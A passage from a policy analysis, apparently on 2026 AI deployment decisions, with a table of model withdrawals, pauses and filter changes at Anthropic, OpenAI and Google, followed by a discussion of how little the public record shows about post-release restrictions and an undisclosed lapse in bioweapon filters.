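| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Yes | Debatable; Anthropic withdrew both over cyber risk, for which its policy has no threshold | No; a government order |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, limited launch, June 2026 | No | Limited at launch | No; a government request |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, after the Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Yes | No; public access continued | Cited only for a review |
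| Anthropic's public models, after similar incidents, mid-2026 | Yes | No known restriction | Risk Report only |
| Fable 5's biology filters, August 2026 | Yes | No; Anthropic loosened them | Unclear |
| OpenAI's August 2026 pause | No | Training and research only | Yes, for work on Astra |
| OpenAI's September 2026 pause | No | Training and evaluation only | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No | Release cancelled | Unclear |
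| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | No | Limited at launch | Unclear |

The companies acted on serious risks several times before release, but never did so afterwards without a government order. This may be because a launch is easier to stop than a running service, and the frameworks contain firmer rules for launches. It may also be because caution before release works well enough to make withdrawals unnecessary. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but there are too few cases to say which matters more.

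### What the public record can show

It is fairly safe to conclude that none of the three companies has withdrawn a major public model for everyone and named its framework as the reason, because a complete withdrawal would be hard to hide. Customers would notice within minutes that a popular model had stopped working, and the Fable 5 shutdown was in the news the same night.

The public record is much weaker for smaller restrictions, because a company can tighten a filter, ban a group of accounts or shorten a list of approved customers without announcing it. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the GPT-4o update proactively, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. If OpenAI could change the default model with so little notice when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, it could also make a chemistry filter stricter without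 anyone outside the company learning why.

Users sometimes see the effect of a restriction. When Fable 5 passes a question to Opus 4.8, the user gets a notice that a filter has acted, but has no way of knowing whether Anthropic recently adjusted the filter because of a discovery about the model.

Companies have reasons both to cite their frameworks and to avoid mentioning them. OpenAI could present its August pause as proof that it takes its rules seriously. But if a company announced that a released model had turned out to be above a threshold, people would ask why it had released the model, and its lawyers might prefer a vaguer explanation. Companies are therefore probably least likely to cite their frameworks in the cases most relevant to this question.

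Restrictions imposed by Anthropic are the most likely to become public eventually, because its Risk Reports must disclose noteworthy changes to its safeguards. OpenAI and Google make no equivalent promise in their frameworks. Some cases may also be described in confidential reports to the European AI Office.

There have also been few opportunities to use these provisions. Anthropic's de-deployment clause was in force from October 2024 to February 2026, but no Anthropic model operated under the ASL-3 safeguards until May 2025. A model could therefore have lost safeguards it was supposed to have only during the last nine months or so of that period.

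In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months on contractors' chats. The gap must have begun by September 2025, while the clause still applied. Whether it was serious enough to require de-deployment is debatable, since it affected contractors and not the general public. But the question never came up while the clause was in force, because Anthropic apparently had not noticed that the filters were off.
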